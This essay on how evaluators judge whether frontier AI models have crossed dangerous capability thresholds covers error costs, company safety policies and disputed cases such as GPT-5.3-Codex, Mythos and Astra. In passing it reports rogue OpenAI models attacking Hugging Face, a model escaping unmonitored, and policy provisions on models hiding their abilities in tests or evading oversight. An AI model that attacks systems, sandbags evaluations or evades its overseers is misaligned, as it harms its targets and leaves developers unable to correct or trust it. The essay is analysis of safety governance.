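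In the worked example with 100 models, 20% were over the threshold, and the best cut-off flagged 42% of the safe ones. An evaluator who believed that 40% were over it would flag 62% of the safe models and miss 1% of crossings instead of 4%. The social loss would rise from 48 units to about 54. An evaluator who believed that only 10% were over it would miss 8% of crossings. The loss would again be about 54 units, so replacing worried evaluators with equally mistaken sceptics would not reduce it.

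People hired to look for danger may also lean towards finding it, just as the officials in Friedman's survey tended to favour whichever statement they were asked to judge. Resignations like those Kokotajlo described at OpenAI may have the opposite effect.

### What a miss can cost

Misses are becoming more expensive for developers, at least in law. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand documents, test models itself and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can impose a fine only if the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently, so a provider whose careful evaluation reached the wrong answer might not be fined.

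California's 2025 frontier AI law set penalties of up to $1 million per violation, for example when a large developer fails to follow its own published safety framework. The law also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith.

The rule for when a financial auditor should warn can show how much such fines might matter. Suppose a developer has a turnover of €20 billion, so the largest EU fine is €600 million, and an alarm would delay a launch, costing €200 million. If a miss has a 5% chance of leading to that fine, a company that cared only about money would want an alarm only if a crossing was at least 87% likely. If the chance of a fine were 50%, that threshold would fall to 40%. A fine of $1 million would make almost no difference in either case.

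Victims may also sue, and lawmakers are still deciding how far developers should be liable. In April 2026 Fortune called Illinois the "latest battleground" for OpenAI and Anthropic as the state considered liability for catastrophes caused by AI.

A listed company also answers to investors. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and OpenAI was preparing to do so. American investors can sue over misleading statements, though usually not over an honest opinion that proves wrong. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about the documents companies file when they sell shares, the Supreme Court held that an opinion can mislead if the company omits important facts about the basis for that opinion. A developer that tells investors its model is below a threshold therefore has a reason to mention its evaluators' doubts.

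Most of these penalties fall on the company, though plaintiffs can also sue individuals. When the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in 2025, they also named Altman and unidentified employees as defendants. But that case concerned how a chatbot responded to a vulnerable user, not a judgment about whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, and companies often pay their employees' legal costs.

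A fine would affect an evaluator mainly through her managers, who may not pass the pressure on. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an analysis of insurance for advanced AI, predicts that managers will put short-term revenue growth ahead of long-term safety. Liability can even make an alarm less welcome, because a written warning that managers overrule becomes evidence of their negligence if a disaster follows. A company that doesn't intend to act on alarms would therefore prefer its evaluators not to write them down.

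### How both biases can coexist

Whether a company benefits from an alarm depends largely on what the alarm obliges it to do. Suppose a dramatic finding brings publicity worth $50 million, and each week of delay to the launch costs $20 million. The company comes out ahead only if the delay is shorter than two and a half weeks. Its evaluators could feel pressure to describe an ability vividly in the launch announcement while judging it to be below the threshold that would trigger a delay.

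The GPT-2 warning did OpenAI very little harm, but a Critical rating under its present policy would be expensive, because the company promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said publicly that its models had found and exploited a previously unknown software flaw. Safety experts thought this met the policy's definition of a Critical cyber capability. Platformer asked OpenAI whether the definition had been met and got no answer, though OpenAI had told Fortune that it was conducting a thorough review.

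Some alarms have cost companies too much to be explained as publicity. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training after the incidents of 2026. Investors may like a company that looks cautious, but leaving computers idle is expensive.

The two biases could also affect different people. An outside researcher who depends on donations and published papers gains most from a striking demonstration, while an internal evaluator who raises an alarm has to tell colleagues that their launch must wait. Published research could then exaggerate the danger of AI models while companies release a model they should have held back.

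## Where safety policies put the burden of proof

The amount of evidence an evaluator needs before raising an alarm and the action the company must take in response both depend on the company's frontier safety policy. A change in the policy can therefore change how much an error damages the same evaluator's career.

### Proof rules and precaution rules

Under a proof rule, a company adds safeguards once its evaluators have shown that a model is over a threshold. If the evidence is unclear, the launch goes ahead without them. Under a precaution rule, the company adds safeguards unless the evaluators can rule out that the model is over the threshold, so it also adds them when the evidence is unclear.

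In the worked example, 20 of the 100 models are over the threshold. Suppose evaluators consider a crossing shown if it is at least 90% likely and ruled out if it is less than about 5% likely.

| Rule | Crossings missed | Safe models flagged | Share of flagged models that are really over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof rule | 79% | Under 1% | 95% |
| Precaution rule | 4% | 42% | 36% |

The precaution rule prevents most of the misses, but 34 of the 53 models that evaluators flag are below the threshold. If an evaluator under a proof rule announced that those 34 models had crossed it, she would have raised 34 false alarms. Under a precaution rule, she only has to say that she can't rule out a crossing, which can accurately describe the evidence even if the model turns out to be safe. If the company treats the model as over the threshold for this reason, it makes a precautionary determination, and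 the evaluator has followed the policy.

She also has to justify an all-clear. Managers can tell from her report whether she had enough evidence for it, without waiting for a disaster. In the earlier example, her penalty was 0.6 for a false alarm and 0.15 for a miss, so she raised the alarm only if a crossing was at least 80% likely. Suppose a precaution rule halves the penalty for an unneeded alarm to 0.3 and adds an immediate penalty of 0.25 for any poorly supported all-clear, even if the model is safe. She would then raise the alarm if a crossing was at least about 11% likely. At that probability, the expected penalty is about the same for an alarm (0.89 × 0.3 = 0.27) as for a poorly supported all-clear (0.25 + 0.11 × 0.15 = 0.27).

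A policy that requires precautions until a dangerous capability is ruled out can't remove every penalty for false alarms, because a delayed launch still costs the company just as much and managers may resent it. It can also reward poor testing, since an evaluator who runs no tests can never rule anything out.

OpenAI uses a precaution rule for some of its day-to-day monitoring. When its monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the flag is a false positive. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so the employee on call can interrupt an expensive training run without first proving that anything is wrong.

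### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is the leading example of a precautionary determination. Anthropic's policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). From October 2024, Anthropic required evaluators to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. If they couldn't, the model needed the next level of safeguards.

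On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never used before. It said it had not determined that the model had definitely crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But the model knew enough about such weapons that Anthropic could no longer clearly rule that out, as it had for every earlier model. In one of its trials, people who used Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet.

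Anthropic ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4, and released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day under the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards.

Several features of the policy made this alarm easy for evaluators to raise. The launch went ahead, and the new safeguards were narrow, including classifiers, which are programs that screen conversations for help with weapons, and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic had published an outline of these safeguards seven months earlier, so the evaluators were asking it to activate measures it had long been preparing. Anthropic also called the decision provisional and said it might relax the safeguards if it later found that Opus 4 was under the threshold.

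Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether the model was over the capability threshold, or whether the same evaluators would have cleared it under a rule that required proof of this. But the case shows that a company can act on an uncertain result without anyone having to overstate the test results.

### The current policies

The newest published versions of these policies differ considerably in what they require of evaluators. The table compares one threshold each from version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy (July 2026), version 2 of OpenAI's (April 2025) and version 3.1 of Google's (April 2026). A zero-day exploit is a way to attack software through a flaw its makers don't know about.

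| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | Automated research: models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI causes a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress | Critical cyber: a model can, by itself, build working zero-day exploits, from minor to severe, against "many hardened real-world critical systems", or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | Weapons: a model gives people with low to medium resources help that adds "expected harm at severe scale" |
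| **Early warning** | No separate level for this threshold | Scores set in advance on automated tests | Alert thresholds, and a lower "tracked" level |
| **What a crossing triggers** | Outside review if the public Risk Report leaves out important information, and a delay in some circumstances | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | A safety case before outside release, and stronger security |
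| **Who makes the call** | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, advised by internal experts | The Safety Advisory Group, which advises company leaders | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| **Who may overrule the evaluators** | The same two executives | Company leaders, whom the board can reverse | Not stated |

Where the burden of proof falls depends on how each threshold is worded, even within one policy. A model reaches Google's threshold for accelerating AI research when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has sped up substantially as a result, so evaluators can't report that a model has crossed it until the speedup has happened. But Google's tracked level for stealth applies when a model is good enough at understanding its situation and evading oversight that the company "cannot rule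 out" the model seriously undermining human control.

Anthropic's policy is also mixed. Its threshold for AI systems that might sabotage the company's work requires only that such sabotage be "plausible", but a model crosses the first part of the automated research threshold only if Anthropic determines that the model could replace the researchers.

OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model "can" do but don't specify how evaluators should treat an unclear result. The policy does let them assume a conservative upper bound if a model may be hiding its abilities in tests. In August 2026 OpenAI's leaders went further and made a precautionary determination on Astra while they were still uncertain. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that determination more than three weeks before OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating.

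An evaluator's alarm may also have less effect if competitors are careless. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Google can count poorly protected models from other companies as a reason to think its own model adds little risk.

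Anthropic makes one argument of this kind harder to use. If it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its own models matter less because of other companies' models, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report instead of just receiving it.

### Early-warning levels

An early-warning level lets an evaluator report that a model is approaching a threshold without claiming that the model has crossed it. Google sets its alert thresholds to flag a model that might reach the real threshold before the next full assessment.

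Suppose the real threshold corresponds to a score of 80, models gain up to 5 points a month, and Google tests them every three months. A model could gain 15 points between tests, so the alert should go off at 65. If progress doubled to 10 points a month, Google would have to lower the alert to 50 or test every six weeks. Its policy allows for both responses.

In April 2026, Google added tracked levels for significant harms that fall short of its "severe" standard. A model reaches the tracked level for weapons, for example, if it creates a material risk of attacks causing that much harm. This lets evaluators report a moderate danger and get a moderate response. OpenAI starts work on safeguards if a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before anyone formally decides that it has.

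The right size for the margin is hard to determine. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give warning while models could still be scaled up about six times before reaching the threshold. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that evaluators had not designed the tests in one area to establish this buffer, because their methods couldn't predict it with confidence. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and in October 2024 it dropped the fixed buffer.

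Its present policy suggests that earlier, easier-to-measure thresholds for automated research might be sensible. METR's mixed verdict on Anthropic's July models shows their value, because an evaluator with only one threshold would have had to choose between an all-clear and a much more serious alarm.

### Thresholds that leave the call to judgement

It is unclear how many systems count as "many" or how much harm counts as "severe", so two careful evaluators could agree on every test score and still disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold. A manager who dislikes an alarm can then dispute the evaluator's reading of the threshold without finding a fault in her tests.

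Precise thresholds are difficult to write. In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, Duvenaud (2024) describes months of work on this problem with a team at Anthropic. The team considered rules that combined certain levels of hacking, planning and social engineering ability, but couldn't defend any one combination. It turned to more realistic tests, such as whether a model could steer someone into a bad decision without arousing suspicion. It then used the results to simulate hundreds of thousands of interactions over a year, and worked backwards to a threshold. Duvenaud thought this was an improvement but still didn't know whether the tests measured the hardest part of a real attack.

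In 2024, Anthropic replaced fixed tests with an approach that leaves room for judgement, because fixed tests could miss new risks or set off an alarm far below the level of real concern. An evaluator who has to follow a fixed test can't correct either error.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how much a definition can matter. Version 3.0 of its policy referred to AI doubling the rate of progress, which readers could take to mean either faster overall progress or more productive researchers. In April 2026 the company clarified that it meant overall progress. If computing power and better algorithms together bring a ninefold gain in a normal year, doubling the rate would bring about an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), because two normal years of progress would fit into one.

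In July, Anthropic settled another ambiguity in the threshold. If progress would have slowed to half its normal rate without AI, but AI tools doubled it back to normal, Anthropic would not count this as a crossing, because progress overall had not sped up. An evaluator judging the same facts in June could reasonably have counted it as one. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize".

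### Alarms with heavy consequences

An alarm that stops a company's work is much harder to raise than one that turns on a filter. OpenAI's policy requires a halt for any Critical rating, whether in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on models it planned to release, and held back its largest training run until August 28. OpenAI says that meeting the new security standards brought "great cost and delays", and that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Some of this disruption came from OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack, not from the Critical rating. But it still gives an evaluator some idea of how much her next alarm could disrupt her colleagues' plans.

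The policy allows a milder response because it requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified the safeguards. A company that had written its Critical standards in advance might have to stop only briefly. That would make an honest alarm easier to raise, but would protect the public less if the standards were weak.

Under Google's policy, an evaluator can raise some alarms without stopping the company's own research. If a model reaches a threshold for misuse, Google must show that its protections against misuse are adequate before releasing the model outside the company, but not before using it internally or developing it further. This exemption for internal work makes less sense for a model that might cause harm during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

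### How Anthropic changed its commitments

Companies often revise their rules as their models get close to triggering them. On May 14, 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger from weapons advice came from large numbers of people getting around the model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal the model anyway. The argument is plausible, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic had to meet it.

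When Anthropic explained its caveat about Claude Opus 4.6 on February 10, 2026, it said that ruling out the ability to automate AI research required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. That promise let the company do some of the safety work required for a model that crosses the threshold without first deciding whether a model had crossed it.

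Two weeks later, Anthropic published a complete rewrite of its policy. In the previous version, it had committed not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under the industry recommendations, developers should make a strong argument that their models are safe, which puts the burden of proof on them, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own.

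Anthropic argues in its policy that a pause by one careful company could let less careful ones set the pace. It still promises to delay development as needed if it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to match its competitors' safeguards if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety. Since April 2026 the policy has stated that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances too.

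Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic's rewrite of the policy broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions, and that the new design depends on flexibility. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, worries in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it won't follow.

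The original policy also had an effect before any model crossed a threshold. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped METR develop such policies in 2023, explains that one aim was to make companies build safeguards urgently, because they would have to stop work if a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic considers this pressure to have worked in the past and now hopes to create it by publishing a roadmap of safety goals. But it describes these as public goals rather than hard commitments, so missing one need not delay a model.

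Under the new policy, crossing a capability threshold is less likely to stop the company's work, so the company has less reason to punish the evaluator who reports it. But if managers expect the rules to be relaxed, they also have less reason to act on the report.

### The rewrite of OpenAI's framework

OpenAI said in its 2025 policy that it expected to update the rules before any model reached Critical. It announced a rewrite on August 18, 2026, eleven days after concluding that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the document dated from 2023, and that OpenAI presented its new safety measures as part of a broader tightening of standards, not only a reaction to the attack.

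OpenAI says it is rewriting its safety rules because they need to cover training as well as release, and to reflect the abilities of future models and the environments in which they work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, points out that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. A policy that applies strong safeguards only after evaluators recognise a danger does not protect against dangers they underestimate.

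In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* made the direction of the rewrite clearer. It said that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Anyone who wanted to continue training would then have to argue that it was safe, even if no evaluator had raised an alarm. OpenAI was still working on a framework to put this into practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

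*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already criticised the 2025 version for generally not saying how certain OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. The critic thought this meant the framework "isn't much of a commitment", but found it better organised than the original and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. The 2025 version also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, a change Goldman and Kahn (2025) put in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI said that persuasion needed solutions across society and didn't meet its definition of severe harm.

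If a company raises a threshold after an evaluator's alarm, the alarm may look false under the new rule even though it was correct under the old one. But some revisions make policies stricter. Google's latest version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, added the tracked levels and raised the security requirement for models that people could misuse. Anthropic has given its trust the power to request outside reviews. Early rules also had to describe models that nobody had yet seen, so some were bound to be wrong.

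### Whether easy precautions make alarms meaningless

If evaluators can flag a model whenever they are unsure, they may flag nearly every model. Leaders might then stop taking the flags seriously, and the company might weaken its safeguards because it has to apply them so widely.

OpenAI has already come close to flagging every new model in cybersecurity. Its models' scores on hacking challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* said the company was therefore planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach the High level.

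Flags carry less information when they are more frequent. In the worked example, 36% of the models flagged under the precaution rule were over the threshold, compared with 20% of all models. If evaluators had to flag every model with a 1% or greater probability of being over the threshold, they would flag 78 of the 100 models, and only about 25% of those would be over it. Leaders would then learn almost nothing from a flag.

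Even if a flag is weak evidence of danger, safeguards can still be useful because they protect against the dangerous models among those flagged. Suppose full-strength safeguards stop 90% of the harm from a model that is over the threshold. Under the worked example's assumptions, the precaution rule would do worse than the proof rule only if applying safeguards so widely weakened them enough that they stopped less than about 30% of that harm. The 30% figure would be higher if false alarms did more damage than the example assumes.

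There is little sign of such a collapse so far. In its current policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve on its ASL-3 protections, more than a year after it first used them. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February 2026, when it released the first model it treated as High in that area. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the companies' own accounts, and they cover a short period.

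There is some pressure in the other direction. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, and said it would keep adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Those adjustments could make the safeguards more accurate, or gradually weaken them if customers complain about every interruption and nobody notices the attacks that get through.

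More levels would help keep alarms informative. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* criticises OpenAI for dropping its Low and Medium levels in 2025. Those levels triggered little action but gave people a scale for comparing models. A company can also follow a precaution with more testing, as OpenAI did with Astra, so that "we cannot rule it out" isn't the final conclusion about a model.

The objection is strongest for alarms with severe consequences. A company can put a weapons filter on every new model and stay in business, but it can't halt development of every new model. If its evaluators could never rule out a Critical rating, it would have to stop building more capable models or change what the rating required.

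## Disputed threshold calls

Even when a policy specifies how to treat unclear evidence, people can disagree about what the evidence shows. Five public disputes since 2024, three about OpenAI and two about Anthropic, give some idea of how evaluators err. Not all concern a formal threshold call, but each involves the kind of judgement such a call depends on.

### GPT-4 and biological threats

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early trial of a biological "tripwire", a test that would warn when a model began to make dangerous information easier to get. The company's Preparedness team recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 and the internet, while the rest had only the internet.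 Everyone had five hours for five written tasks, one for each stage of making a biological threat. The biologists with GPT-4 used a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions.

Graders who didn't know who had used the model scored the answers on a 10-point scale. With GPT-4, experts scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness, while students scored 0.25 and 0.41 higher. GPT-4 didn't make either group faster or more inventive. None of the differences was statistically significant by the team's standard, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

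Critics objected to OpenAI's standard for statistical significance. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. A team that makes many comparisons will find some "significant" results by luck, so OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. If OpenAI corrected for all 50 comparisons (five measures, five tasks and two groups), the threshold for each was 0.1%. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, without the correction.

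The correction works like a higher decision cut-off. The table assumes that the 50 comparisons are independent and that a real effect is typically 2.5 times as large as the random error in measuring it.

| | 5% standard | 0.1% standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of at least one false alarm in 50 comparisons, if the model gives no help** | 92% | 5% |
| **Chance of missing a real effect in one comparison** | 20% | 72% |

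Marcus argued that the correction was needless. It guards against trying many comparisons and reporting whichever one worked, but this study had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate. He thought OpenAI had underreported the risk, probably by accident. Walsh (2024) noted that without the correction, the study would have found that the chatbot could help people who want to make biological threats.

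Some of Marcus's other evidence is weaker. Experts with GPT-4 did better than those without it on all five tasks. He compared this to five coins all landing tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to have better biologists, every result would have favoured GPT-4. He also pointed out that four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 succeeded at the task on formulating a pathogen, compared with one of the 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, a split at least that favourable to it would occur about 17% of the time.

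OpenAI had already conceded part of the argument in its report, which said that common statistical methods aim to limit false positives, but that false negatives are "potentially much more costly" when judging model risk. The team therefore knew its method leaned towards misses. It also published the size of each gain and said that GPT-4 might help experts find information about biological threats, which a team trying to hide a danger would have had little reason to do.

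Neither standard could show whether GPT-4 was dangerous. With enough participants, even a trivial gain would be statistically significant, and nobody knew how many extra points would bring a person closer to making a weapon. The study also tested written answers rather than laboratory work.

Later models reached OpenAI's High level. In June 2025, the company's head of safety systems said he expected some successors of its o3 model to do so, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI then gave that rating to ChatGPT Agent, which NTI's *Risky Business* described as the company's most advanced system at the time. These ratings show that the team was right to build a tripwire, but not that GPT-4 had already crossed it.

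To raise an alarm, the Preparedness team would have had to tell colleagues that a product already on sale might be dangerous, while a miss would have been almost impossible to prove. Critics publicly faulted the study for leaning towards an all-clear, but no public evidence suggests that this affected its authors' careers.

### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic relied mainly on a staff survey when it judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below its threshold for automating AI research, because the model had already mastered most of the company's automated tests. The model's system card, from February 2026, reports that none of the 16 staff members surveyed thought it could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

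Anthropic had reservations about relying on subjective judgements. Also, 16 people are too few to show that hardly anyone at a company holds a view. If one in six employees thought the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 5% of the time.

The result of such a survey can depend on whose answers the company checks. Suppose 4 of 16 employees think a model could do the job and 12 don't, but a quarter of each group misreads the question and ticks the wrong box. Before any checking, the count is 6 yes answers, 3 of them mistaken.

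| Whose answers the company checks | Final count in favour |
|---|---|
| Nobody's | 6 |
| Only those who said yes | 3 |
| Only those who said no | 7 |
| Everyone's | 4 |

Checking only the alarming answers removes the mistaken alarms but leaves the mistaken all-clear. The number of alarming answers would fall further if one of the three remaining employees changed her mind because she thought the follow-up question meant her answer was unwelcome. Each conversation could still be reasonable, as could each rerun when an evaluator repeats only the tests that gave alarming results.

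Later evidence hasn't settled whether the February judgement was right. METR found that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, but that finding was about the models Anthropic had in July, five months after the judgement.

An employee who says yes in a survey risks less than an evaluator who raises an alarm alone, because her answer is one of many. But she may own shares that would lose value if a launch were delayed. Pride could also affect her answer either way, because she may like to think that her work is hard to automate, or that she helped build a model that can do it.

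### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the model was the first to reach the indicative threshold on all three of the company's hacking tests. The tests covered professional-level puzzles, break-ins to web applications with real flaws, and multi-step attacks in mock networks. The model completed 12 of the 15 mock attacks, compared with 8 for the previous version.

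OpenAI considered passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. It gave the rating as a precaution, because it couldn't rule out that the model had the ability. However, Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in its suite of multi-stage attacks, so the rating could have been a false alarm. OpenAI had prepared the safeguards against misuse over several months, though, and the launch went ahead.

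The public dispute was about different safeguards, which protect against a model that deceives or sabotages its developer. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported a complaint from the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. The group said that OpenAI's policy required these safeguards for any model with a High cyber rating and that OpenAI had apparently not put them in place. If the group was right, OpenAI had broken California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January.

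OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It had added a note to the system card calling its policy's wording "ambiguous". In the note, OpenAI said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in proxy tests, and that experts including the Safety Advisory Group had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the policy didn't look ambiguous to him. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the alleged violation remained unproven.

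OpenAI applied two different burdens of proof to the same model. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy. Yet it wrote that the mock attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and evaluators at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model continue to make progress after tens of hours of analysis. This evidence would make it hard to rule out that the model could work against its developer unnoticed, though it doesn't prove that it could.

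The difference is consistent with unequal penalties. OpenAI had the misuse safeguards ready, so being cautious about hacking caused it little difficulty. But it wrote that its internal monitoring, which checked the model's actions only afterwards, would not have been adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks. If its advisory group had been unable to rule out autonomy, this would have created a problem for a launch meant to help OpenAI regain the lead in AI coding. However, OpenAI may have sincerely believed that the danger required both abilities, and no public document shows that the burden of the safeguards influenced its advisers.

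OpenAI accepted many false alarms when screening its model's answers, where each one inconveniences only one customer. In a deliberately difficult test, the screening program caught 89% of the risky answers, but only 24% of the answers it flagged were risky. OpenAI said it had chosen to catch as many dangerous interactions as possible, even though this would sometimes block harmless ones.

The Hugging Face attack in July renewed the argument. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) that a model that attacked another company clearly had long-range autonomy. The attack showed that the danger was real, but it involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier.

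The legal penalty for a miss may also be smaller than it appears. The February complaint could have led to millions of dollars in fines, but even the July attack fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Nobody has reported a penalty for the people who advised OpenAI.

### Claude Mythos Preview

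Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, saying that the model's hacking ability was a leap beyond earlier models. It gave access to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Critics, including Altman, who ran a competing company, accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, which put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in the ability to discover them.

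A defender who learns of a flaw can often repair it without building an attack, while an attacker needs a working exploit. A model that mainly improves exploitation could therefore help attackers more than defenders, which would be a reason to restrict it even if claims about its ability to find flaws were inflated.

Government tests also support the view that the ability was real. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. The institute concluded that the gains it had seen in Mythos Preview weren't limited to one family of models. This makes it less likely that Anthropic exaggerated, but it also means that restricting one model could protect the public only temporarily.

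Critics could still be right that Anthropic made the model sound more exceptional than it was. A seven-month lead is large in a fast-moving field, but if the trend continued, ordinary progress would have produced the same ability by about November. Whether the lead justified the restriction depends on how much software defenders could repair in the meantime, which a test of the model can't measure.

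The restriction cost Anthropic sales but brought it publicity and a role in protecting other companies' software. In June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. An evaluator who had argued for the restriction might have faced two months of complaints about lost revenue, while one who had cleared the model could have been blamed quickly, since a hacking ability is easy to demonstrate. There is no public account of what happened to Anthropic's evaluators after either the restriction or the June review.

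### Astra and the Critical cyber threshold

OpenAI had already been accused of missing a threshold crossing when it made its decision on Astra. In July, several safety experts told Nolan that the models behind the Hugging Face attack appeared to meet OpenAI's definition of Critical. Johnston thought a plain reading of the policy put the models over the threshold, but acknowledged that the wording left room for dispute. One condition requires exploits "of all severity levels", and the attack might not have used the most severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system.

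OpenAI later said it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. The company has since deactivated the unreleased model, according to Fortune (2026), so outsiders can't test whether it was over the threshold.

OpenAI made its first decision on Astra after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. On the night of August 6, it concluded that it couldn't rule out a Critical ability, and it told the public the next day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would expand its testing and slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

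By September 1, OpenAI had more evidence and confirmed the rating. Astra got a perfect score on a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in a browser component. OpenAI warned that the score might be inflated, because the model could have learned about the flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled and used a different one. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws.

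The strongest evidence came from laboratory attacks on widely used software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and standard research tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. Astra broke out of a browser's protections in 29 hours. The experts found that this version lacked some normal defences, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also gained full control of an operating system within 12 hours.

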